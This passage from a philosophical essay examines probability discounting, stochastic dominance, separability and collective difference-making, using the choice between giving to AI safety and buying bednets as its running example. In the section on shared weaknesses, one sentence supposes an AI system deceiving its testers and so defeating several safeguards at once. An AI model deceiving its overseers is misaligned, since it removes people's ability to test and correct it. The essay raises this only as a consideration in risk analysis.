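Barrett defends ignoring unlikely effects by appealing to a form of separability, the principle that parts of the world a choice doesn't affect should not change how its options rank. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* explains the principle's appeal with an old objection to judging the world by people's average welfare. On that view, whether having a child makes the world better depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their lives count towards the average that the child would raise or lower. That seems absurd, since nothing anyone does today can affect ancient Egypt.

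People who ignore unlikely outcomes face a similar objection. In Kosonen's examples, a gambler with savings is more cautious than a penniless one about the same 1% chance of losing $1,000, and Pascal pays the mugger only if he already has some hope of heaven, even though paying doesn't affect that hope. The money example is an imperfect test of separability because $1,000 matters more to a poor person, so savings should have some influence on the choice, though they should make the gambler less cautious.

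Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 1 in 100,000 and extinction is the worst possible outcome. A tail discounter with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 ignores it. Astronomers then discover that a galaxy too far away to reach contains either immense happiness or immense suffering, with equal probability, and that either would far outweigh anything at stake on Earth. The worst outcome is now extinction here combined with suffering there, which the discounter still ignores. But extinction here combined with happiness there falls in the middle of the range of outcomes, so the discounter counts it. The discovery therefore raises the value they place on a project that would remove the risk from nothing to about half its full expected value.

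Difference-making discounters avoid this by subtracting the savings, the hope of heaven and the galaxy.

### Why discounters cannot have both principles

The drawback of leaving out events nobody can affect is that difference-making discounters sometimes choose stochastically dominated options. Kosonen sets out a short proof that anyone who rejects fanaticism must give up either separability or stochastic dominance.

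Here is the proof with small numbers. A safe option saves one life for certain, and a risky one has a 40% chance of saving four. A distant planet called Twin Earth will have between zero and three happy inhabitants, whatever anyone here does. The table shows the number of lives in each state.

| Probability | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
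| Twin Earth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe plus Twin Earth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky plus Twin Earth | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last two rows both give each outcome from one to four lives at least a 20% chance. The safe row puts the remaining 20% on one life and the risky row puts it on four, so the risky option stochastically dominates the safe one when Twin Earth is included. Separability then implies that the risky option is also better when Twin Earth is left out.

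The proof works for any probability, however small. If the chance of success is 1 in 10 billion, the proof requires 10 billion possible population sizes for Twin Earth and a prize of 10 billion and one lives. Anyone who accepts both principles must therefore prefer that chance to saving one person for certain. They must also prefer even smaller chances of even larger prizes, which makes them fanatics.

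The two discounters give up different principles. Suppose both use a threshold of 45%, which is unrealistically high but fits the table. Difference-making discounters ignore the 40% chance of success and pick the safe option whether or not Twin Earth exists, so they choose a dominated option if Twin Earth exists. Absolutist stochastic discounters pick the risky option if Twin Earth exists and the safe one if it doesn't. They never choose a dominated option, but their choice depends on a planet they can't affect.

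Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that fanaticism is highly plausible compared with the consequences of rejecting it, which include rankings of options that depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. However, Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, shows that separability and stochastic dominance contradict each other whether or not one accepts fanaticism.

Russell's proof uses a St. Petersburg lottery, W, which creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W is clearly better than either. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are therefore better than X here and Y there. Suppose an extra coin determines how X and Y turn out. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates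 twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, they swap. Each lottery still has the right probabilities, but X and Y together always create exactly twice as many lives as W, the same as two copies of W. This is a contradiction, because the two copies would have to be both better than X and Y together and equally good.

This weakens the case for subtracting the background. That case relied on separability being obvious enough to justify choosing dominated options, but anyone who accepts stochastic dominance now has a proof that separability has exceptions. Russell concludes that we should not trust strong intuitions about separability. The alternative is to deny that enough happiness in one galaxy can always make up for a loss in another, for instance because the value of each galaxy has an upper limit.

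Defenders of separability can also restrict it to lotteries with finitely many possible results. This avoids Russell's contradiction, and the Twin Earth proof still works. But Russell suspects that any reason to accept the restricted principle is also a reason to accept the full one. Wilkinson adds that the restricted version would let today's decisions depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St. Petersburg game.

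Wilkinson prefers to restrict separability to background events that are statistically independent of the options, as events in ancient Egypt usually are. This restriction also avoids Russell's contradiction, which depends on lotteries that share coins, and it blocks the Twin Earth proof, because Twin Earth is empty exactly when the risky option succeeds. But Wilkinson has another proof that uses an independent background, and it supports both fanaticism and almost all the verdicts of expected value theory. A discounter who respects stochastic dominance must therefore let some independent events that they cannot affect change their choices.

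In the earlier paper, Wilkinson argued that this could require such a discounter to take a gamble because nobody knows how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, even though the discounter knows they would decline it whatever archaeologists discovered. Fanatics have a similar problem, though. They consider two independent St. Petersburg games equally good, but whatever prize the first one pays, they will wish they had chosen the second.

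### How uncertainty about the world can settle a choice

Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, builds a theory on the view that distant events bear on choices. In this theory, an option is permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. On its own, this rule seems far too weak. It would allow someone to prefer a 51% chance of saving ten lives to a 50% chance of saving a thousand, since neither option dominates the other. But Tarsney found that uncertainty about the rest of the world makes many more options dominant.

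A gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. In isolation, neither the gamble nor doing nothing stochastically dominates the other. Now suppose the person choosing cares about the total value in the world, measured in lives, and is very unsure what that total is. For any level of total value, success lifts the world to that level if it would otherwise have been up to two lives short. Failure drops the world below that level if it would otherwise have been less than one life above it. Success and failure are equally likely, but the first interval is twice as wide as the second, so the gamble makes the world more likely to reach that level unless the probabilities of neighbouring totals change very steeply. If this holds for every level, the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing.

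This requires the probability distribution for the background to have large tails, which means roughly that the probability of extreme totals falls no faster than exponentially. A Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves back to back, meets this condition, but a normal distribution doesn't. The distribution must also be wide compared with what is at stake. Tarsney measures its width by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Given large tails, any option with finitely many possible results and a higher expected value than its rival will dominate that rival if the distribution is wide enough.

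The necessary width is much greater when the expected value comes from a small chance of a huge benefit. Tarsney illustrates this with a Laplace distribution that has 95% of its probability within 500 lives of its centre. Each gamble in the table has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability *p* of saving lives.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Higher expected value than doing nothing if *p* exceeds | Dominates doing nothing if *p* exceeds |
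|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25226 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030047 |

The two conditions are almost the same for the modest gamble, but for the long shot, dominance requires a probability twelve times higher than expected value does.

Economists have found the same effect with money. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) considers an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, which many people turn down. If their wealth is already uncertain, with a Laplace distribution and a standard deviation of at least $156, accepting the bet stochastically dominates refusing it. In an earlier study that the paper cites, 71% of a bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, rejected a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Mu and colleagues suggest that people judge each gamble apart from their other risks, which economists call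 narrow framing. Difference-making discounters do this on principle. The study shows that the habit is common and that it easily leads people to turn down a better chance of reaching any given level of wealth.

### Where a donor's chance falls

The more uncertain people ought to be about the total value in the universe, the wider the distribution should be. Tarsney argues that they should be very uncertain. About 100 billion humans and probably more than 10²¹ vertebrates have lived on Earth, and nobody knows whether their lives were good on average. The universe also has no known maximum size. Tarsney concludes that the interquartile range must be at least about a billion lives, and perhaps very much larger.

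For a choice between a sure benefit and a small chance of an enormous one, Tarsney derives a rule of thumb. The long shot dominates if its probability is greater than roughly

sure benefit ÷ interquartile range.

The formula no longer depends on the size of the prize once the prize is much larger than the interquartile range. The table applies the rule to AI safety. Its middle column takes the 2.5 lives that $10,000 of bednets would save as the sure benefit.

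| Chance of averting a catastrophe | Interquartile range needed to beat saving 2.5 lives | Largest sure benefit it beats if the range is 1 billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.5 million lives | 1,000 lives |
| 1 in 370 million | 925 million lives | 2.7 lives |
| 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion lives | 0.1 lives |

If the range is a billion lives, Tarsney's minimum, a 1 in a million chance beats the bednets by a wide margin. The updated estimate for a $10,000 gift, 1 in 370 million, is too close to the threshold to judge, because the rule is accurate only to within about a factor of two. Kosonen's original estimate of 1 in 10 billion is too low, but would be high enough if the range were somewhat more than 25 billion lives. Tarsney thinks it quite plausible that the range is larger than 100 billion, in which case a 1 in a billion chance of preventing an existential catastrophe would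 dominate saving 100 lives. A chance of 1 in 10³⁰ would require far more uncertainty, and Tarsney thinks people may reasonably decline it.

A chance that falls short still has value, whereas a difference-making discounter would value it at zero. The donor may choose either the gift or the bednets. The threshold also depends on the value of the alternative, so the same chance might beat a cup of coffee but not a thousand bednets.

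The rule of thumb assumes that the long shot can't backfire, which matters a great deal for AI safety. A gift that might cause a catastrophe makes very bad totals more likely, so it can't dominate unless such totals were already fairly likely. With a Laplace distribution, Rethink Priorities' 70:30 split between good and bad effects, and 12 trillion lives at stake, dominance requires an interquartile range of about 20 trillion lives. That is 20,000 times Tarsney's minimum, though still tiny compared with the number of vertebrates that have ever lived. The necessary range also grows with the stakes, so appealing to an astronomically large future makes dominance harder to establish for interventions that might backfire. If the future could contain 10⁵² lives, a figure Tarsney takes from Bostrom, the range would have to be of that order.

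### Objections to Tarsney's theory

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, objects that if stochastic dominance is the whole of rational choice, we can't rank two options when neither dominates, which Sempere calls absurd. Sempere would use dominance as a backup for cases in which expected values fail, such as those with infinite values. The objection is serious, but much of Tarsney's argument still holds. People who accept expected utility theory also have to reject dominated options, so enough uncertainty about the background limits how much risk they can avoid too.

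The theory may also demand too much. With Bostrom's figures for the mugger, the rule of thumb lets an impartial Pascal refuse if his interquartile range is a billion lives. But if it is above about 340 billion lives of 80 years each, he has to hand over his wallet, because doing so stochastically dominates keeping it. Tarsney anticipates that some gambles that look like muggings will turn out to be dominant, and replies that we would then have learned something about those gambles, because the case for stochastic dominance is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about tiny probabilities. This reply is consistent, but it won't reassure people who adopted discounting so that they could refuse muggers.

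Tarsney uses a story to defend a claim many people will find hard to believe, that the population of distant galaxies could determine where they should donate. Methuselah is the only conscious being who will ever exist. He can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500, and either choice seems reasonable. Then he learns that a box will afterwards add a random number of happy or unhappy years to his life, drawn from a very wide Laplace distribution. The safe option no longer guarantees him 100 good years, and the risky one now gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100, so he no longer has a reason to choose the safe option.

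The story is persuasive about Methuselah because all the years are his own and he cares only about their sum. Tarsney argues that the same reasoning applies to a utilitarian who cares about the sum of everyone's welfare. It is less persuasive for donors who care specifically about what they achieve, because their box contains other people's lives, which they had already left out of consideration.

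Tarsney also assumes that the background is independent of what the act achieves. This assumption is doubtful if, for example, a donor is unsure whether digital minds or insects are conscious, because the answer affects both the value already in the universe and the value of the future the donor might save. And if the universe is infinite, as it may well be, his results depend on how infinite worlds should be compared, and there is no agreement on that. Tarsney acknowledges this gap, but points out that expected value theory handles infinite worlds at least as badly.

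### Small differences in a large risk

Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that rejecting tiny probabilities of huge rewards isn't enough to rule out fanatical choices in real decisions about extinction, because the risk of extinction is neither close to zero nor close to one. People who want to rule out such choices altogether have to say that some sure benefit is better than any sufficiently small *reduction* in the risk, whatever the initial risk.

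Tarsney shows that this leads to circular preferences. A person who ignores any change in probability of 1 in 10,000 or less might face 10,000 equally likely states. They can take 10,000 steps, each of which saves one life in every state but loses 10,001 lives in one state, a different one each time. They approve of every step, because the benefit is certain and they ignore the unlikely loss. After the last step, each state has gained 10,000 lives and lost 10,001, so the outcome is certain to be worse than at the start.

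The problem arises even without subtracting a baseline. Tarsney describes quantile discounting, a rule that compares the whole outcomes of two options percentile by percentile and chooses the one that does better at almost every percentile. With a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe, bednets do slightly better than AI safety except in a narrow range around the fifth percentile, so the donor buys bednets. Someone who looks only at how the world might turn out can therefore reach the same verdict as the difference-making discounter, but they end up with the same circular preferences.

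Tarsney's preferred solution lets people have no preference between a sure benefit and a small change in risk, and lets their earlier choices constrain their later ones. Someone in the example could take 9,999 of the steps but would then have to refuse the last. Similarly, a donor could keep choosing bednets over tiny reductions in risk until one more such choice would complete a series certain to leave the world worse. Tarsney thinks going that far might be unreasonable, but not obviously irrational.

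## What happens when many people each ignore their own small chance?

In Tarsney's example, one person takes 10,000 steps and ignores an unlikely loss each time, and the world is certain to end up worse. The outcome is no better if a different person takes each step, but then nobody controls the whole series. Kosonen argues that probability discounting therefore leads to each-we dilemmas, Derek Parfit's term for cases in which each person follows a theory correctly but together they do worse by that theory's own standard.

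### A million shots at one asteroid

In Kosonen's main example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. Many defence systems could fire at it. Each is very unlikely to hit the asteroid and costs a little to fire, but if enough of them fire, one will probably hit it.

Suppose a million systems each have an independent 1 in a million chance of hitting. The probability that they all miss is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 0.37. If everyone fires, the Earth has about a 63% chance of survival.

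If a launch costs $10,000, spending that money on bednets instead would save 2.5 lives. An operator who ignores effects less likely than Buffon's threshold gives the launch no value and buys bednets. If all the operators do this, they save 2.5 million people from malaria, but the asteroid then almost certainly kills everyone, including those people. If they had all launched instead, they would have saved about 5 billion of the 8 billion people now alive, in expectation.

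Operators who maximise expected value fire regardless of what they think the others will do. If everyone else fires, one more shot matters only if all the others miss, so its chance of making the difference falls to 0.37 in a million. With 8 billion lives at stake, that shot still saves about 2,900 lives in expectation. Players in a prisoner's dilemma are usually selfish, but the operators in Kosonen's case all want the same thing, and discounting stops them from getting it. Discounting also removes a common defence of voting, that a tiny chance of deciding an election is worth having because the result affects millions of people.

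The number of people needed for such a disaster depends on the threshold. If 10,000 people each ignore a chance just below Buffon's threshold, they can together give up a 63% chance of averting a catastrophe. The same loss takes about 145,000 people with Condorcet's threshold and about 2 quadrillion with Monton's. If everyone alive ignored one chance just below Monton's threshold, they would together give up only about a 1 in 250,000 chance.

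People who ignore only unlikely *outcomes* can also fail to fire, but only if they expect others not to fire. If a collision is otherwise certain and nobody else will fire, one person's shot gives the Earth a 1 in a million chance of survival, which that person ignores. If each person expects a few hundred others to fire, survival becomes likely enough to count, and each has a reason to join in. With AI, survival and catastrophe are both already likely enough to count, so someone who ignores only unlikely outcomes can value a donation without predicting what other donors will do.

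In a footnote, Kosonen gives a closer parallel for outcome-based rules. Many asteroids are heading for the Earth, each is unlikely to hit, and each defence system can target only one. With a million asteroids and an independent 1 in a million chance for each, the probability that at least one hits is 63%. If each operator considers only whether their own asteroid will hit, they all ignore the danger. They do so because they describe the outcome narrowly, as in the example of extinction by the hour. If they instead treat "an asteroid hits the Earth" as one outcome, its probability is 63%, and they count their own contribution to reducing it. An AI company could make the same mistake by listing the ways its system might cause a catastrophe and dismissing each one separately as too unlikely.

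A broader description doesn't help people who ignore unlikely effects of their own acts. If twenty AI companies each add half of Buffon's threshold to the risk of catastrophe, each ignores its own addition, even though together they add ten times the threshold. A single company could ignore the risk from each of its releases in the same way.

### Counting the group's chance

Kosonen thinks discounters can avoid these results only by accepting collective difference-making, the principle that one should ask whether a group's chance of changing the outcome is negligible, not only whether one's own is. On one reading, if the group's chance is above the threshold, each member values their own contribution at its full expected value, so the asteroid operators fire.

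Kosonen applies this to AI safety. The same assumptions that give a $10,000 gift a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe give people who together donate $1 billion a 1 in 100,000 chance. Kosonen considers this large enough to count. It is above Condorcet's threshold but only a tenth of Buffon's. Replacing Kosonen's 0.1% risk with the 5% survey median raises the group's chance to 1 in 2,000, which is five times Buffon's threshold.

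Discounters could instead lower the threshold until each-we dilemmas no longer arise. Monton's threshold nearly does this for one-time choices, and it still lets Pascal refuse Bostrom's mugger. But it also restores the gift's full value.

Kosonen concludes that the No Difference Argument fails whether or not collective difference-making is correct. If it is correct, donors have to count their small share of a substantial chance. If it is incorrect, difference-making discounters cannot answer cases like the asteroid, and those cases discredit their rule. Kosonen adds that the details of the principle therefore don't matter for this argument.

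They do matter if there is a middle position. A discounter might accept a narrow version of the principle that covers the operators, who face the same choice at the same time, but not thousands of scattered donors who support different projects over several decades. The operators would then fire, and the donor would still buy bednets. This version needs a justification beyond the fact that it gives those two answers.

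Discounters might also deny that each-we dilemmas discredit a theory. Ordinary morality has them too. Parents who each put their own child first can leave every child worse off, yet few people think parents should stop caring more about their own children. But each of those parents is trying to help a different child. The operators' rule is much harder to excuse, because they share a single aim and the rule makes them almost certain to fail at it.

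Even if the principle holds, some work may still be too unlikely to help. If Kosonen's estimates for other causes are proportional to spending, $1 billion spent on pandemic prevention has a 1 in 500 million chance of preventing extinction, and the same amount spent on asteroid detection has a 1 in 330 billion chance. Both chances are below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds.

### Why should other people's chances count?

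In a comment on *Summary*, a forum post about Kosonen's argument, Michael St. Jules objects that someone who judges acts by their consequences has no good reason to accept collective difference-making. Such a person compares the options they have. A donor can choose whether to give, but can't choose that everybody gives. The group's chance of success is a fact about an option the donor doesn't have, so it is unclear why it should affect the donor's choice.

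This is a strong objection to the principle, but it doesn't justify discounting, and St. Jules concedes that discounting small differences may be wrong for other reasons. An operator who maximises expected value only needs to compare firing with not firing, and will fire. Discounters need to consider the group's chance to reach the same answer, so if they can't use it, none of them fires and nothing stops the asteroid.

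Kosonen briefly considers several ways to justify the principle. Some philosophers think that groups have reasons for action even if their members have never coordinated and never will. On this view, the operators as a group have a reason to save the Earth, and each may have a reason to do their part. But a group's reasons may not carry over to its members when most of them are doing nothing. An operator who fires alone does their part and makes some sacrifice, but will almost certainly achieve nothing.

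Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Many voters think of their vote as a little progress towards their candidate's victory, although they don't expect it to decide the election, and Nefsky thinks they are right. Nefsky doesn't think it is enough to appeal to the chance of casting the deciding vote, because that chance can be so small that for practical purposes the vote won't make a difference.

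In *The problem of collective impact*, Asker (2023) argues that helping in this sense requires two possibilities: that the outcome will not happen, partly because too few people act in a certain way, and that it will happen, partly because enough of them do. If passengers are bailing out a sinking ship with buckets and it could still sink or be saved, each bucketful can help. But if infallible pumps are about to start, the ship is safe anyway and the bailing is superfluous, even if it is what keeps the ship afloat.

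A donation to AI safety seems to meet these conditions, since nobody knows whether a catastrophe will happen or whether enough people will work to prevent it. Research that builds on other research is also a bit like bailing out a boat. The asteroid case fits less well because a shot that misses contributes nothing to the one that hits, and Kosonen is unsure whether Nefsky would apply the account there. The account may therefore help AI safety donors more than the asteroid operators, whose case made the principle seem necessary.

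It is also unclear how strong a reason to help would be. Nefsky objects that appeals to expected value sometimes give people reasons so weak that a minor convenience could outweigh them. Asker argues that Nefsky's own account can't provide a strong enough reason in every case it is supposed to cover.

A donor needs to weigh the reason to help against the 2.5 lives that bednets would save. If the strength of that reason depends on how much the gift is likely to achieve, the donor is back to a chance of 1 in 370 million. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why giving a million dollars would be better than giving one. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks holds that people are obliged to contribute only if they can raise the probability of success to an appropriate extent. That condition seems sensible, but it brings back the individual probability that collective difference-making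 was supposed to replace.

Rule consequentialists follow the rules whose acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule of firing at asteroids would have better results than a rule of ignoring small chances, so on this view the operators should fire. St. Jules replies that nobody can choose the rules everyone else follows, and that adopting a rule because it would work well if everyone shared it may lead to worse results when they don't. A good rule for giving to AI safety would also have to account for what others give, because if everyone put AI safety first, the field would receive far more money than it could use.

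Evidential decision theory connects one person's choice to the group's more directly. Its proponents ask how well things are likely to go *given* that they act in a certain way, whether or not the act causes the result. If the operators think alike, one operator's decision to fire is evidence that others are firing too. With Buffon's threshold, it has to be evidence of only about 100 shots.

The $10,000 donor needs a much stronger connection to other donors' decisions. With a chance of 1 in 370 million per gift, the decision to give has to be evidence of about 37,000 gifts to reach Buffon's threshold, or 2,600 to reach Condorcet's. More than half of the field's funding comes from one large organisation, whose decisions probably have little to do with how a small donor thinks, so 37,000 looks unrealistic, though 2,600 is conceivable. St. Jules doubts that correlations between people on Earth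 matter enough, but thinks we may well live in a multiverse with many similar decision-makers. In his view, there could be so many that working on the long-term future is plausible even for someone who ignores small differences.

### Which people and which choices to pool

Anyone who counts the group's chance has to decide who is in the group. Kosonen asks whether it includes small children, animals, intelligent aliens or AI systems. Evidential decision theorists can count others in proportion to how similar their decisions are to one's own. Another option is to include only people working on the same project.

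But leaving people out creates new each-we dilemmas. Kosonen imagines many planets, each with its own approaching asteroid and one unreliable defence system. If the operators on each planet ignore the others, nobody fires and every planet is lost, although at least one would probably have survived if they had all fired. If everyone is included, however, almost any small chance may be part of a substantial total in a large enough universe, so people might never discount at all.

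Barrett's main reason for ignoring unlikely effects of one's own act was that decisions shouldn't depend on parts of the world one can't change. Counting distant operators also undermines this reason. Under Kosonen's principle, an operator should hold fire if nobody else faces such a choice but fire if enough others do, even if those others are in another galaxy.

The choice of group also matters for ordinary donors. The table uses the same assumptions as the estimate of 1 in 370 million for a single gift. The small organisation is an invented example with 200 donors who each give $10,000.

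| What the donor counts | Chance of averting a catastrophe | Above Condorcet's threshold? | Above Buffon's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gift of $10,000 | 1 in 370 million | No | No |
| The same gift every year for 40 years | 1 in 9 million | No | No |
| All gifts to a $2 million organisation | 1 in 1.85 million | No | No |
| The whole field's budget for 2026 | 1 in 2,000 | Yes | Yes |

Donors should buy bednets if they consider their organisation's supporters as a group, but give to AI safety if they consider the whole field. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests that a $10 gift could even count as part of a trillion-dollar effort by humanity to reduce existential risk. An effort that large would easily be enough, but none exists. Kosonen leaves open whether many people need only face similar choices or whether enough of them must also act. It is also unclear what a group should do if its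 members disagree about the probabilities.

Even a precise rule would be hard to apply, because people rarely know what choices others face. Suppose a donor thinks there is a tiny probability that countless other agents face choices like theirs. Kosonen points out that ignoring small chances and taking them seriously would each justify itself here. If the donor ignores this possibility, the group is small and ignoring small chances is the right policy, but if the donor takes it seriously, the group is enormous and small chances deserve attention.

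### When a million chances are really one

The asteroid operators do well together because their chances are independent. Suppose a million people each pay a mugger who has a 1 in a million chance of having magic powers and keeping his word. If everyone pays a different mugger and the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that somebody gets a reward. If they all pay the same mugger, the chance is still 1 in a million, because every reward depends on the same man, so Kosonen's principle still allows the group to ignore him.

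The expected number of rewards is one in both cases, so someone who only adds up expected rewards would be indifferent between them. In the asteroid case, everyone has reason to care whether the defence systems' chances of working are independent. If all the systems use the same guidance software, and it has a 1 in a million chance of working, firing a million shots is no more likely to succeed than firing one.

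AI safety efforts share some weaknesses but not all. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven technical methods for preventing AI systems from causing harm, and considers seven ways they might fail, to see how much their weaknesses overlap. No method guarantees safety, so many researchers favour defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that some may hold when others fail. This works only to the extent that the safeguards fail in different circumstances. An AI system that could deceive its testers, for example, might defeat several safeguards at once. Projects can share non-technical weaknesses too, since much safety research is useful only if companies adopt it in time.

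A shared weakness limits what a group can achieve, but the group's chance becomes negligible only if that weakness is almost certain to cause failure. Suppose a million projects each have a 1 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe, but they can succeed only if AI companies cooperate, and there is a 10% chance that the companies will. Given cooperation, each project's chance is 1 in 100,000. If those chances are independent, at least one project is then almost certain to succeed, so the group's overall chance is about 10%. That is much lower than the 63% chance if the projects were fully independent, but still a thousand times Buffon's threshold.

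A shared condition can push the group's chance below Buffon's threshold by itself only if its probability is less than 1 in 10,000. A mugger's magic powers are surely that unlikely, but it would take great confidence to say the same of companies adopting safety research or of the research being ready in time.

Kosonen's estimate of 1 in 100,000 doesn't assume independence, because it starts with what the whole $1 billion would achieve. The estimate for the whole sum should already include any shared weaknesses, and dividing it gives the chance for a single gift. Independence matters more when someone multiplies one project's chance by the size of the field.

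### A career as one choice

Some discounters already pool choices that a single person makes over time. They hold that a person should evaluate relevantly similar choices together and shouldn't discount if the total probability is above the threshold. Kosonen attributes this view to Monton and to the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith, who thinks people may ignore tiny probabilities but don't have to.

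The pedestrian who considers a lifetime of road crossings is already adding up small risks, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats seatbelts the same way. The risk of dying in a car is only about 1 in 500 million per mile but about 1 in 100 over a lifetime, so it makes sense to adopt a policy of always wearing a seatbelt.

St. Jules's objection is much weaker here. A driver can choose to wear a seatbelt on every journey, but a donor can't make everyone else give. People therefore have a reason to pool their own choices that doesn't apply to pooling them with other people's. Pooling their own gifts rarely helps small donors, though, as the table's row for 40 annual gifts shows.

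In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues for maximising expected value by considering series of choices. When people consider the larger series to which a decision belongs, all but the most risk-averse would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. This is persuasive for choices that succeed reasonably often. But a donor whose gifts each have a 1 in 370 million chance of success will almost certainly never see one succeed, so the donor could still be averse to long shots when considering a lifetime of giving.

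Pooling makes more difference to researchers. On the generous estimate, the median researcher has a 1 in 32,000 chance of averting a catastrophe over a 40-year career, or about 1 in 1.3 million per year. Someone who ignored chances below Condorcet's threshold would start the career if they treated it as one choice, but not if they decided one year at a time.

After 32 years, the same researcher has eight years left, with a total chance of about 1 in 160,000, just below Condorcet's threshold. The researcher should stay if the earlier years still count towards the total, but otherwise should give the remaining work no value, even if it is as useful as the work of the first eight years. People who ignore unlikely effects of their own acts will find it awkward to count the earlier years, because nothing they do now can change those years.

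Nefsky thinks that people who can help to limit climate change ought to avoid driving and flying enough of the time, but that a particular drive on a sunny Sunday need not be wrong. Similarly, this account of obligation doesn't require judging each year of a researcher's work separately. A researcher who has done enough might be free to leave without having to show that the remaining years would be worthless.

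## Is it benevolent to care about one's own effect rather than how the world goes?

Greaves and colleagues argue that wanting to make a difference oneself often isn't benevolent, though donors who buy bednets because their own chance of averting an AI catastrophe is tiny usually see themselves as trying to do good. They define a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one option to another if and only if it is better. Purely benevolent people who agree about what is good therefore share a single aim. People who want to make a difference have separate aims, which philosophers call agent-relative, because each wants the improvement to come from their own act.

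In many decisions, caring about one's own effect leads to the same choice as caring about how the world goes. Someone who maximises the expected difference they make, compared with doing nothing, chooses the same options as someone who maximises the expected value of the world, because they only subtract the expected value of doing nothing from every option. Greaves and colleagues (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) object only to some ways of caring about one's own effect.

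### Two would-be rescuers

Abdullah and Jacinta are each walking past a pond when they see a child drowning. There is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to save the child, but Jacinta wants to do good, so she jumps in before he can. Suppose he would have had a 95% chance of success and she has an 80% chance. She will probably save a life, but she has raised the child's risk of drowning from 5% to 20%.

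Jacinta cares about her direct causal impact, the good she does herself. She could instead ask how much better things go if she acts than if she does nothing. On that measure her jump makes things worse, so wanting to make a bigger difference would stop her from jumping. In a talk on her work with colleagues, Hilary Greaves applies the distinction to careers. An animal lover might want to work in a shelter, but could do more for animals by working at a bank if half the salary would pay for three shelter workers.

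Difference-making discounters compare outcomes, so they don't share Jacinta's fault. If someone else would fund the same AI safety project anyway, a donor should already have accounted for that in δ.

Comparing outcomes can still lead to strange wishes. Suppose Jon is going to help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon always wants to have made the bigger difference, he will hope that the landslide is severe. Hardly anyone thinks this way about their own life. It would be crazy to hope for an illness that takes 14 years off your life instead of one because treatment would win back more years. But Jon can't affect how severe the landslide is. If he could, his effect on its severity would count as part of the difference he makes, and he would choose the mild one. Greaves and colleagues therefore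 base their argument on choices under uncertainty, where wanting to make a difference can lead people to choose worse acts.

### Evie's aversion to risk

Evie, the philanthropist who prefers global health to preventing extinction, might say she does so because she dislikes risk. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, for instance $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150. Greaves and colleagues point out that risk aversion explains Evie's choice only if it applies to the amount of good *she* does, which they call difference-making risk aversion.

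Their other philanthropist, Mustafa, has a milder version of the attitude. He is choosing between two health charities and thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. One looks slightly better on average, but he splits his $1,000 between them to cut his chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25%.

Someone averse to risk in the total value of the world can favour the opposite choice from someone averse to risk in the difference they make. Suppose a fire insurance policy costs $500 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying out $400,000. On average the buyer loses $100, but someone averse to risk in their total wealth may sensibly buy it, because it pays out when they would otherwise be ruined. Someone averse to risk in the difference the policy makes will refuse it, because they will almost certainly lose $500. Likewise, a gift to AI safety will probably do nothing, but if it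 does help, it does so in a case where the world would otherwise have gone very badly.

The comparison no longer holds if survival might be worse than extinction. Suppose extinction has a value of zero, and survival has an 80% chance of being worth 100 and a 20% chance of being worth −100. The expected value of survival is 60. Someone who gives losses five times the weight of gains would value it at 80 − 100, or −20, and prefer extinction. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* discusses decision rules under which people should sometimes hasten human extinction, and takes no position on whether this discredits the moral theories involved. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports an argument that people should be risk-averse when choosing on behalf of future generations, and that this makes preventing extinction less desirable because survival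 also carries serious risks.

Aversion to risk in the world's total value can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for preventing a catastrophe, depending on how bad the future might be. Either way, it doesn't provide the reason Evie wanted, which was that her own gift would almost certainly achieve nothing.

### Swap and sweeten

Greaves and colleagues use a case called "Swap and sweeten" to show that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence. A fair coin determines both how good the world will be if the agent does nothing and what each of two acts would achieve. The amount *x* is small but positive.

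| | World if heads | World if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Act B | 10 | 20 + *x* | 0 | 20 + *x* |

Under act A, the world's value is equally likely to be 10 or 20. Under act B, it is equally likely to be 10 or slightly more than 20, so B stochastically dominates A. Someone who cares only about how the world goes should choose B.

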